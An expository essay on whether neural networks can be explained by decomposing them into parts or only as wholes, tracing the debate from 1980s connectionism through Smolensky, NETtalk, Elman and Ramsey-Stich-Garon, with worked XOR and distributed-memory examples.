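# Holistic and analytic-synthetic methods for understanding neural networks, from early connectionism to deep learning

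## What it means to analyse a system into parts and rebuild it

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Engineers choose the layout of the units and run a training procedure that adjusts the connections until the outputs are good enough, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. The resulting network may translate French or write software without anyone knowing how.

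Researchers have disagreed for some forty years about what it would take to explain a neural network. Some use the analytic-synthetic method, in which they separate a network into parts, find out what each part does, and try to rebuild the whole behaviour from the parts. Others are holists, who think that a network computes only as a whole and that it is a mistake to look for parts with their own functions. The dispute goes back to the psychologists and computer scientists of the 1980s who modelled the mind with small networks and called their programme parallel distributed processing (PDP). It has returned with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks, including language models. Biologists and philosophers of science have had much the same argument about cells and brains, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

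### Units, weights and training

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activation. Each connection has a positive or negative weight, which sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers another's activation. The program computes a unit's activation by multiplying the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adding up the products, and applying a fixed rule to the total. The oldest rule, a threshold, sets the activation to 1 if the total exceeds some number and to 0 otherwise. Input units receive the data, output units give the answer, and hidden units sit in one or more layers between them.

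*Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a chapter of James McClelland's online handbook of PDP models, describes the standard way to train such a network. The weights start out small and random. For each example, the procedure compares the output with the right answer, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. This requires a smooth rule in place of the abrupt threshold, so that small changes in a weight have small effects. Only the output units have right answers to match, so any job a hidden unit ends up with is a by-product of reducing the error at the output.

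Current language models use a design called the transformer, a stack of layers that each update a list of numbers for every word or word fragment in the text. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "it" can draw on those for the noun it refers to. Neurons, heads and layers are the obvious candidates for parts, although Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network does not naturally divide into those units.

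### Analysis and synthesis

Analysis, from the Greek for "loosening up", breaks a whole into components, and synthesis, from the Greek for "putting together", combines components into a whole. Ritchey (1991), in *Analysis and Synthesis*, argues that every synthesis builds on an earlier analysis and every analysis needs a later synthesis "to verify and correct its results". Ritchey therefore thinks the common view of them as rival ways of thinking, with analysis as the cold, reductive one, is a plain misunderstanding.

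Ritchey's example is a nineteenth-century dispute about the ear. In 1863 Hermann von Helmholtz, working from careful anatomy and the acoustics of his day, proposed that the middle ear splits a complex tone into simple tones, each of which excites its own resonator in the inner ear and travels to the brain along its own nerve. The problem with this analysis emerged when he tried to rebuild the ear from its parts. The rebuilt ear could not account for harmonics or for combination tones, the extra tones that people hear when two notes sound at once, so he had to add a separate hypothesis that the middle ear distorts incoming sound. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann started with the whole ear, asking what it accomplishes and what problem it must solve to do so. He concluded that the middle ear passes the pressure wave on almost unaltered. Ritchey reports that modern measurements mostly favour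 Riemann.

Sharkey and colleagues describe the same cycle for neural networks. Researchers decompose the network into simpler components, hypothesise what each component does and how the components interact, and then test the hypotheses. If the test fails, either the hypotheses were wrong or the researchers divided the network in the wrong places, and it can be hard to tell which.

### Decomposition and localization

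The fullest account of how scientists do this in practice is *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers of science Bechtel and Richardson, which draws on cases from biochemistry, genetics and neuroscience. Decomposition, in their sense, means dividing up a system, and Ylikoski's *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* explains the two ways of doing so. A functional decomposition divides the system's activity into component operations, which a researcher can often do by reasoning alone. A structural decomposition divides the system itself into component parts. Localization connects the two by assigning an operation to a part, and this assignment is always a hypothesis.

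Such hypotheses tend to grow more complicated in a regular way, which Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, illustrates with language. In 1861 Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. This is simple localization, which assigns a whole ability to one place. Even when it is right, it explains little, because it identifies what produces speech but not how. In 1874 Carl Wernicke distinguished several language-related tasks and assigned them to different areas, which Bechtel and Richardson call complex localization. Processing still runs in one direction, with each area passing its output to the next. Researchers then usually find backward connections through which later stages affect earlier ones, and the model becomes what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system.

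The macaque visual system can be analysed into parts even though the parts are highly interconnected. Bechtel cites a 1991 model by Felleman and Van Essen with 32 brain regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of the number possible. Most of these connections run in both directions. Yet different regions handle colour, shape and movement. The parts have only "first-order independence", meaning that one can state what each does while granting that the others constantly modulate it.

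Ylikoski points out that the mature version of localization does not require a part to be one continuous region or to serve a single function, nor does it require processing to be linear. People who mock localization usually have phrenology or the Broca stage in mind. Ylikoski also thinks a failed localization can teach more than a successful one, because a simple hypothesis that fails usually fails in an informative way. The mature version still requires that the components can be studied separately, so that what each one does makes sense in isolation. That requirement is somewhat hard to reconcile with a system whose parts constantly modulate one another.

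### Near-decomposability

The standard view is that a part can safely be studied by itself if the system is nearly decomposable. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, uses this term for systems in which the interactions among parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part.

He asks the reader to imagine a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the building is heated unevenly, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms will still differ from one another. After several days the temperature will be even throughout the building. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. Once the temperature within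 a room has evened out, one thermometer is enough to measure it.

The criterion can be expressed numerically using a table with a row and a column for every cubicle, where each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of difference. In the table in *The Architecture of Complexity*, the rates between adjoining cubicles are 100 inside a room and 1 or 2 across a wall between rooms. If one lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small bound, ε. How small ε has to be depends on how good an approximation one wants.

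Simon admits that very few conceivable tables look like this, but he still expects to find such systems everywhere. He argues for this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts and has to put down his work whenever the phone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces every time. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. Simon concludes that systems are more likely to evolve if they can be assembled from stable pieces, because others would take too long.

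The watchmaker parable may not apply to neural networks, because gradient-based training does not assemble a network from finished pieces.

Training starts from small random weights, usually with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next, and changes all the weights together. The table of weights has no blocks at the start, and whether training produces any has to be measured.

Simon also saw that the argument might run the other way. Complex systems without this structure may exist and simply escape human understanding, in which case the world looks nearly decomposable because people overlook the rest of it. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, presses the worry hard. Analysis and synthesis are inverse operations, he argues, only if the parts keep their properties when someone cuts the links between them, and he sees no reason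 to grant this for brains. He cites the biologist Richard Levins, who described systems whose subsystems evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". A trained network might well belong in that class. (Schierwagen uses "integrated" for systems that nobody can decompose, which is nearly the reverse of Bechtel's usage. Here the word keeps Bechtel's sense.)

### Three claims called holism

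The word "holism" covers at least three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The mildest holist claim is that nobody can predict the whole by studying its parts in isolation. Simon holds something close to this. Even someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction may find it difficult to infer what the whole will do, and so "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". This claim is compatible with the analytic-synthetic method, because synthesis restores the interactions and would add little if studying isolated parts were enough.

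Weak holism makes the stronger claim that a part's role depends on the rest of the system and cannot be found by studying the part alone. Riemann followed something like this principle when he insisted on determining the role of each component of the ear from its relation to what the whole organ does. Bechtel's notion of integrated systems also readily allows for it. Others think it already breaks the scheme. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience contains explanations in which both decomposition and localization fail, and in a follow-up paper they attribute this to context-dependence and global constraints. Whether the scheme still works depends on how much a role can vary before it stops being a role. If a part does different things in different conditions, a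 researcher can record each one with its conditions. But if its contribution changes with every input in no describable way, stating its "role" amounts to describing the whole network again.

Strong holism is the view that only the whole system computes and no part has a computational role of its own. It is the only one of the three claims that directly contradicts the analytic-synthetic method. Distributed representation, the connectionist scheme in which each item is a pattern over many units, makes strong holism tempting. Bechtel rejects a closely related view in his replies to advocates of dynamical models of the mind. Ylikoski thinks the evidence already rules out the extreme version for brains. He also objects that nobody has much idea how to study such a system beyond describing what it does.

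### A network small enough to take apart

A five-unit network shows how much these claims differ. Its task is exclusive or (XOR). It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

No single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or directly from the two inputs. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ must be greater than 0. It must turn on when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. It must also stay off when both inputs are 1, so w₁ + w₂ must be less than θ. These conditions can't all hold, because two numbers that each exceed a positive θ add up to more than θ.

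Two hidden units solve the problem. The first has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 0.5, so it computes OR, coming on when at least one input is 1. The second has the same weights but a threshold of 1.5, so it computes AND, coming on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from the OR unit and a weight of −2 from the AND unit, so it comes on only when exactly one input is 1. The table shows the results for all four inputs, before and after deleting a hidden unit by holding its activation at 0.

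| A | B | OR unit | AND unit | Output, whole network | Output without the AND unit | Output without the OR unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Deleting the AND unit gives one wrong answer in four, and deleting the OR unit gives two. Deleting both also gives two, although adding the separate effects would predict three. With neither hidden unit, the network gets two answers right. Restoring only the OR unit raises the score to three, restoring only the AND unit leaves it at two, and restoring both raises it to four. The AND unit adds a correct answer only when the OR unit is present, so neither unit contributes a fixed amount of accuracy.

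The activations of the hidden units can be combined linearly to give XOR, since OR minus AND equals XOR for every input. But the effects of the individual units on the score do not add, and, as the inequalities show, no weighted sum of the two inputs can compute XOR either.

The mildest holist claim is true of this network, because someone who knew only that it contained an OR unit and an AND unit could not say what it computes. Changing the weight of −2 to 1 makes the output plain OR, and also raising the output threshold to 1.5 makes it AND. Weak holism is partly true of the network. The AND unit detects the same thing whatever the rest of the network is like, but it suppresses a wrong answer only because of the OR unit and the negative weight. Strong holism is false of the network, because each hidden unit's role can be stated in a sentence, and those roles, together with the connections,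 are enough to reconstruct the network's entire behaviour.

Training can produce these parts without anyone designing them. In an exercise in *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a network with this layout starts from random weights. After 210 passes through the four examples, one hidden unit acts much like an OR unit. The other becomes an AND unit later, and the network solves the problem before the 300th pass.

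Other sets of parts also work. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations*, describe a network with a single hidden unit, which computes AND. The inputs also feed the output unit directly, so OR doesn't need a hidden unit. From other starting weights, the handbook's network can learn one hidden unit for "A and not B" and another for "B and not A". With clean thresholds, deleting either of those units loses one correct answer and deleting both loses two, so this time the losses do add up. All of these networks give the same four answers, so an observer couldn't tell from the answers alone which parts a network contained.

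## What early connectionists said about wholes and parts

The idea that a brain might store knowledge in no particular place predates connectionist computer models. In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed pieces of their cerebral cortex, and tested them again. How badly a rat did depended mainly on how much cortex it had lost, and much less on which part. Lashley called this mass action, and by 1950, after some thirty years of searching, he still had not found where memories were stored. His experiments may be weaker evidence than he thought, because a rat can navigate a maze by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements, and if it loses the area for one of these it can use the others. Lashley could therefore have seen the same results even if the cortex were made up of several specialised areas.

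In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked a mathematical version of the question, namely which properties of a whole picture a machine can work out by adding up evidence from small pieces of it. The simple perceptron they studied has many detectors, each covering a few points of the picture, and one output unit that adds up their weighted signals and compares the total with a threshold. Papert (1988) recalls in *One AI or Many?* that a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but it takes a very large one to learn whether a figure is a single connected object.

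A figure made of three long parallel bars shows why connectedness is hard to compute when each detector covers only a small region. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If one link goes up and the other down, the figure is connected. If both go the same way, one bar is left unattached. No detector covers both ends, so the total compared with the threshold is a contribution from the left end, plus one from the right end, plus a constant from the middle. The totals for the two connected figures add up to the same number as the totals for the two disconnected ones, because each version of each end occurs once in each pair. So, as with exclusive-or, no threshold can have both connected figures above it and both disconnected ones below it.

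Papert wrote his essay when connectionism was coming back into fashion, and he admitted that he was not a neutral observer. He found it remarkable that the movement attracted both behaviourists and holists, who are usually opposed. Behaviourists could like a machine that starts with almost nothing and learns from stimulus, response and feedback, while holists could like the idea that information in a network has no fixed location. Papert attributed part of the revival to a broader cultural turn away from hard-edged rationalism. He granted that holistic storage is possible, as in a hologram, where destroying part of the record makes the whole picture a little worse rather than removing a particular piece. But he wanted to know what he called the cost of holism in each case.

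Papert's example was a network that needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn exclusive-or. This task combines detecting the input (1,0) with detecting (0,1), and each is much easier to learn by itself. He and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, combining tasks can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. Papert expected the newer networks to scale very badly too. He was wrong about this, since today's language models are trained in much the same way on an enormously larger scale. But tasks can still interfere with one another when they share weights.

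### One set of weights for many memories

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), the two-volume work that made connectionism popular again, came out of a discussion group that began meeting in San Diego in 1982. Rumelhart and McClelland explain that the group chose the name partly to emphasise distributed representations. In *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the first volume, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart define a distributed representation of an item as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which also takes part in the patterns of many other items. A local representation instead uses one unit per item, so a network that represents chimpanzees has a chimpanzee unit.

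Memory works in the same way. An inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network, but the weights can re-create it when part of it appears. Because each weight helps to store many patterns, Hinton and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to point to the place that holds a particular memory.

Suppose, for example, that an output unit has two inputs and no threshold, so its activation is the weighted sum of its inputs. It must output 4 for the pattern *a* = (1, 1) and 2 for the pattern *b* = (1, −1). The weights (3, 1) do both, because 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2. Both memories depend on both weights. Setting the second weight to zero changes both outputs to 3, and setting the first to zero changes them to 1 and −1.

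The weights can still be separated in another way, into one part for each memory. The pair (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1), or 2*a* + 1*b*. By itself, (2, 2) gives 4 for *a* and 0 for *b*, while (1, −1) gives 0 for *a* and 2 for *b*. Subtracting one memory's part from the weights therefore erases that memory and keeps the other.

| Weights | Answer to *a* | Answer to *b* |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), both memories stored | 4 | 2 |
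| (3, 0), second weight set to zero | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1), first weight set to zero | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1), after subtracting 2*a* | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 2), after subtracting 1*b* | 4 | 0 |

Each memory is spread over both weights, but its own contribution lies along a direction in weight space. Cutting connections one at a time will not reveal that direction.

The earliest network memories worked like this. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in a chapter of *Perspectives in Memory Research*, describe how these memories stored each association by adding a multiple of the input pattern to the weights. On recall, each stored memory contributes to the answer in proportion to the overlap between its input pattern and the new one. To calculate the overlap, multiply the two patterns entry by entry and add up the results. For *a* and *b* the overlap is 1 − 1 = 0, so neither affects recall of the other.

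Most patterns are less considerate. Replace *b* with *c* = (1, 0), which must also give 2. The same rule now adds (2, 2) for *a* and (2, 0) for *c*, and the resulting weights, (4, 2), give 6 and 4, both wrong. A procedure that corrects its errors can still find weights that work, namely (2, 2). But with two weights no more than two patterns can avoid overlapping altogether, so anyone who wants to store a third has to put up with some interference. (Current networks appear to face the same squeeze on a much larger scale, under the name of superposition.)

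Hinton and colleagues regard the overlap between patterns as mostly a good thing. Its effect is called generalization when the items are similar and interference when they are unrelated. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also alters what it will infer about gorillas, because the two animals have similar patterns. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes cancel the effect on the part of the pattern that all apes share, leaving the liking for onions specific to chimpanzees. A network with one unit per animal would need a separate mechanism to do this.

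Sharing also costs less precision than one might expect. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network that goes from the spelling of a word to its meaning through a middle layer, in which each unit comes on for any of a whole set of words. The unit sends input to every semantic feature that belongs to any word in its set, and a semantic feature comes on only if all the active middle units support it. A unit that responds to "cat" may respond to nineteen other words too, so by itself it says little about which word is present. But usually the only features that all the active units support are those of a cat. If a proportion *p* of words have a given feature, each middle unit serves *w* words, and *u* middle units are active for each word, the chance that a wrong feature comes on is

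*f* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1))^*u*.

With *p* = 0.01, *w* = 20 and *u* = 10, this probability is about one in 40 million. With *p* = 0.2 it rises to about 86 percent, so the scheme depends on the features being rare.

The chapter reaches a similar result for position in space. Suppose each unit responds to a dot anywhere within a circular zone, and the zones overlap. The accuracy with which the units locate the dot is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k* − 1), where *n* is the number of units, *r* the radius of the zones and *k* the number of dimensions. In two or more dimensions, larger zones therefore locate the dot more accurately. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. This breaks down when many dots fall within the same zones, because the units' activity no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another.

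Hinton and colleagues also trained a small spelling-to-meaning network, with 20 middle units, to associate 20 three-letter strings with randomly chosen meanings. After long training, it was right 99.9 percent of the time. Removing a middle unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words and did not make it lose any one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

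Hinton and colleagues then added noise to every connection of the middle layer, which reduced accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent in a slightly faster version of the test, and retrained the network. It relearned much faster than it had first learned from the same level of accuracy. More surprisingly, accuracy also improved on words left out of the retraining, although the pairings were random and unrelated. Every weight helps to encode the retrained words, so retraining removes noise from every weight, which also helps the omitted words. A network with a separate unit for each word would not behave like this, and they call the effect a signature of distributed representation. It is probably the best evidence in the two volumes that such a network does not store each memory in a separate place.

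Hinton and colleagues accept that brains have specialised areas, and they call it a common confusion to think that the evidence for localization counts against distributed representations. A network still needs different modules for very different things, such as mental images and sentence structures, or, within a sentence, the one who acts and the one acted upon. The patterns are distributed within each module, an arrangement they describe as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Simon's building of well-insulated rooms was somewhat similar, except that one thermometer was enough for a room, whereas the differences between units carry all the information in a module.

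### "Interactional" rather than reductionist

Some critics thought connectionism was an attempt to reduce psychology to neurophysiology and eventually to physics. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that they saw their work not as reductionist "but rather as interactional". They were trying to understand thought as a property that emerges from the interactions of connected units. They called a phenomenon emergent if nobody could understand or predict it by studying the lower-level elements in isolation.

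Rumelhart and McClelland give the example of a diamond, which is hard because of the way its carbon atoms line up in a lattice. A single atom has no hardness, so studying atoms one at a time won't reveal that diamonds are hard. But the atom's features are still necessary for the explanation, because they determine what kind of lattice it can form. Someone who studies only the whole diamond is left with the bare fact that it is hard. Rumelhart and McClelland likewise hold that one can't understand societies without knowing a good deal about individuals. They write that the whole is different from the sum of the parts and attribute the difference to nonlinear interactions, in which the effect of one part depends on what the others are doing.

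Rumelhart and McClelland's second, more practical objection to radical reductionism was that nobody can find out everything at once. A psychologist often has to start with a rough account at the higher level, and can learn a lot that way. But they would not accept this as an excuse to ignore what is already known about the level below.

The passage makes the mildest holist claim, that the parts in isolation do not predict the whole. It also claims that the way units interact can't be predicted from the isolated units, which puts it at or near weak holism. It is not strong holism, because Rumelhart and McClelland say that the behaviour of the whole becomes predictable once the study includes the interactions, and that the higher level is to be understood mainly through them. Somebody who thought that no part had any role of its own could hardly say this. Studying the elements together with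 their interactions is more or less what Ritchey means by a synthesis that follows an analysis.

Other remarks in the same volume sound more holistic. Hinton and colleagues warn that people who wire up a network by hand, with one unit per concept, tend to think they understand it, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the entire pattern of interacting influences produces the network's behavior. But this warning is about labels on units, and it comes in a chapter that explains in detail how particular networks work.

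The diamond example may also make the problem look easier than it is. Carbon atoms are all alike and the lattice repeats, so a chemist who understands one small piece understands the rest. A trained network has thousands of different weights in no obvious order. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compares studying such networks to asking a physicist for the paths of twenty particular particles in a gas of 10,000 particles with 10,000 different masses and 500,000 different forces between them. A physicist would normally compute averages instead. Studying the interactions is good advice, but people may not be able to understand the result.

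### Smolensky's level between symbols and neurons

If the units and their interactions are the real mechanism, it is unclear what role remains for the concepts and rules that psychologists had used until then. One suggestion at the time was that a network is to a psychological theory as machine code is to a program in a high-level language, so psychologists could ignore the network. Rumelhart and McClelland rejected this comparison because high-level code matches machine code exactly only when a compiler has translated one into the other, and no compiler produced the brain. They preferred Smolensky's suggestion to them that psychological theories relate to networks as Newtonian mechanics relates to quantum theory. Newton's laws are simpler to use and nearly right over a wide range, but they fail in some situations, and quantum theory is needed to explain when and why.

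Smolensky's own paper turns this into a set of hypotheses, which he says he is formulating, not defending. The conceptual level contains the things people consciously think with, such as the word "coffee" or a rule of grammar. The neural level contains cells and synapses. He places connectionist models between these two, at what he calls the subconceptual level, where the entities are the activations of single units. Each unit stands for something finer than a concept, and a concept is a pattern of activation across many units. The most relevant hypothesis here is that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive thinking is generally possible only at the subconceptual level, so descriptions in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise.

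One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. He and a colleague built in its knowledge by hand. One set of units represents whether quantities such as the current and the voltages go up, go down or stay the same. Each unit in a second set stands for one combination of these changes that physics allows. Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is spread over all the units for the combinations it permits.

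Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always gets the right answer, as if it were applying the laws of physics one after another. If the information is contradictory, it settles on the answer that violates as few constraints as possible, whereas a program built on strict rules might deduce anything. A rule-based account of the network is therefore an approximation that works well under ideal conditions and fails under others. Smolensky thinks an important job of the finer theory is to work out the range in which the approximation holds.

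A second example concerns what counts as a part. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for "cup without coffee" from its pattern for "cup with coffee". Smolensky works this out with a toy set of features. The remainder includes hot liquid and burnt odour, but also brown liquid touching porcelain and brown liquid with curved sides, so it represents coffee in the context of a cup. Starting from a can of coffee or a man with coffee would give a different pattern. These patterns are similar enough to have similar effects in the rest of the network, but none of them is the pattern for coffee as such. Smolensky says that the context is inside the symbol in the network, whereas the context of the word "coffee" in a sentence is the other words around it.

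Learning elsewhere in a network can change a part's effect in the same way. Young children often say "went", and later, for a while, "goed". In Rumelhart and McClelland's network model of this, some connections reliably produce "went" as long as the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. Once the network is learning many regular verbs, other connections push strongly towards "-ed", and the old ones, though no weaker than before, are no longer strong enough to produce "went" reliably.

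These cases fit weak holism almost exactly, since the coffee pattern has a role that depends on the rest of the network. Smolensky also treats each connection as a soft constraint, so a positive weight from one unit to another means that if the first is active, the second should be too. Because any such constraint can be overridden, he says in one place that soft constraints "have no implications singly" and that only the entire set has any. This is about as close as he comes to strong holism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon would soon take a similar idea much further.

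Taken literally, the statement seems too strong. Smolensky has just explained what a single positive connection contributes, and that contribution remains when other connections outweigh it. The weight of −2 in the exclusive-or network of OR and AND units never determines an answer on its own, but one can say exactly what it does. It does follow from Smolensky's argument that nobody can predict the network's conclusions from one connection. Similarly, he argues that when such a network fails, the fault can't in general be assigned to a particular state or component, and he credits training procedures with solving the problem of how to distribute the blame.

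### What connectionists found inside their networks

Connectionists took networks apart from early on, so they did not think networks were beyond analysis. One of the best-known cases is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to pronounce English. English spelling is a good test because it has both rules and exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". NETtalk takes seven letters at a time as input and outputs the sound of the middle one. It has 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, and the output units represent features such as voicing and tongue position.

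Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained NETtalk by back-propagation on the 1,000 most common English words until it got 95 percent of the sounds right. A version without hidden units never got beyond 82 percent. They estimated that the network's 18,629 weights could hold about 80,000 bits, whereas a dictionary of some 20,000 words with their pronunciations needs nearly two million. Yet a somewhat larger version, with 120 hidden units, got 77 percent of the sounds in that dictionary right before any training on it. The network must have picked up regularities, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg wanted to know what form these took.

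Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded the activity of NETtalk's hidden units for every letter of every word. On average, about 20 percent of the units were highly active at a time. This put the code between a purely local one, which would have activated one or two units, and a "holographic" one, which would have involved all of them to some extent. A few units were easy to label, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity.

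Single units were mostly uninformative, so they looked at patterns of activity across units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as a "c" pronounced like a "k", they averaged each hidden unit's activity over every occurrence of that pairing in the training words. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in an 80-dimensional space. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest points into groups, then the closest groups into larger groups, until there is a single tree.

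The tree separated vowels completely from consonants. It then divided the vowels by letter and grouped the consonants by similarity of sound. Nobody had labelled the letters as vowels or consonants, although the output features, which describe how the mouth makes each sound, would have helped separate them. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchy apart from some details.

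Anyone comparing the three networks weight by weight would have concluded that they had nothing in common. Their shared organisation appeared only when researchers examined the hidden layer as a whole, as a holist would predict. But that organisation was a division into kinds and subkinds, which is a sort of analysis. One weakness of the method is that it averages over all the words in which a pairing occurs, so the clustering cannot show how the code for a letter changes from word to word.

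Language raises that problem sharply, because a word's contribution to a sentence depends on its position. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) described a network whose memory is a copy of its own hidden activations from the previous step, which it receives together with the next word. He trained such a network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked "boy" and "girl" as more alike than "boy" and "chase". From word order alone, the network nevertheless learned hidden patterns that fell into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, human and non-human.

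In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) turned to more complicated sentences. He also objected to the feeling, which he thought was fairly widespread, that "distributed" entails "unanalyzable". The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with 23 vocabulary items, in which verbs had to agree with their subjects and clauses could sit inside other clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The network learned the grammar only when he started with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. After training, its predictions were close to the true probabilities of each next word. For example, "chases" normally needs an object after it, but in "boys who Mary chases" the object, "boys", has already appeared, and the network predicted a verb next.

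Elman found clustering too indirect for his purpose, since it shows which states are similar but not how the network moves from one to another. He instead used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations of the 70 hidden units vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. He then followed the network's state along these directions, word by word.

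The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", which share the relative clause "who boys chase" and had not occurred in training. The two paths stayed apart along the second component throughout the relative clause and came together at the main verb, when the number of the subject no longer mattered. The first and third components together distinguished verbs that require an object, verbs that allow one, and verbs that rule it out. Clauses inside other clauses followed roughly the same path as the main clause, but each level of embedding shifted the path to another region of the space. The differences became blurred after about three levels.

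Subject number had a direction rather than a unit of its own, just as the two memories had directions in the space of weights. The code also depended on context. The pattern for "boy" as a subject differed from the pattern for "boy" as an object, much as coffee in a cup differed from coffee in a can. But this holism is weak enough to permit analysis, because the pattern varied in the same systematic way from sentence to sentence, and one can describe that variation without describing the whole network again.

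Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network of Elman's type on strings from a grammar with a small number of states. The network could learn to recognise the grammatical strings perfectly, and clustering showed that its hidden patterns also recorded the path by which it had reached its current state. Elman, discussing related work by the same group, notes that the patterns matched the grammar's states but also made finer distinctions that the task did not require. A list of the grammar's states would therefore have predicted the network's answers correctly but described its hidden patterns incompletely.

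Elman pointed out that principal component analysis is linear and the network is not, so the analysis may give only a partial picture. Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. The second component varies with whether the subject is singular or plural, but the output units might get that information from somewhere else. To find out, someone would have to shift the hidden state along that component in the middle of a sentence and see whether the predicted verb changed from singular to plural.

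## The case that only the whole network computes

Elman's results fit weak holism, because the pattern for "boy" depended on its place in the sentence in a way he could describe. A defender of strong holism, however, has to show that no analysis will find parts with computational roles of their own. Few people have argued for this explicitly, but many more have made similar arguments about beliefs, brains, or the limits of human understanding. The best case for strong holism has to draw on all of these.

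### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the ordinary assumption that beliefs are distinct states with contents, each of which can affect a person's thinking on one occasion and not on another. They call this view propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could use either belief, or both, to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which of them he used.

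In a semantic network, an older model of memory drawn as a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, every stored proposition has its own node. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, or check whether a search for an answer passed through a particular node.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network in which no distinct part represents a particular proposition. Their Network A has 16 input units, eight encoding an animal and eight a property, along with four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it by back-propagation on 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have fleas", until the output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither proposition was in the training set.

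If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, Network A has 68 weights and five biases. A bias is a constant added to a unit's total input, and it acts as a threshold. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore describe the information as "stored holistically". They say it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular proposition helped to cause an answer.

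Ramsey and colleagues also trained a Network B on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and nobody could identify which differences stored the new proposition. They argue that all the possible networks that store "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. NETtalk gives reason to doubt this claim, since its three versions shared a hierarchy despite their different weights, although all three had learned from the same words.

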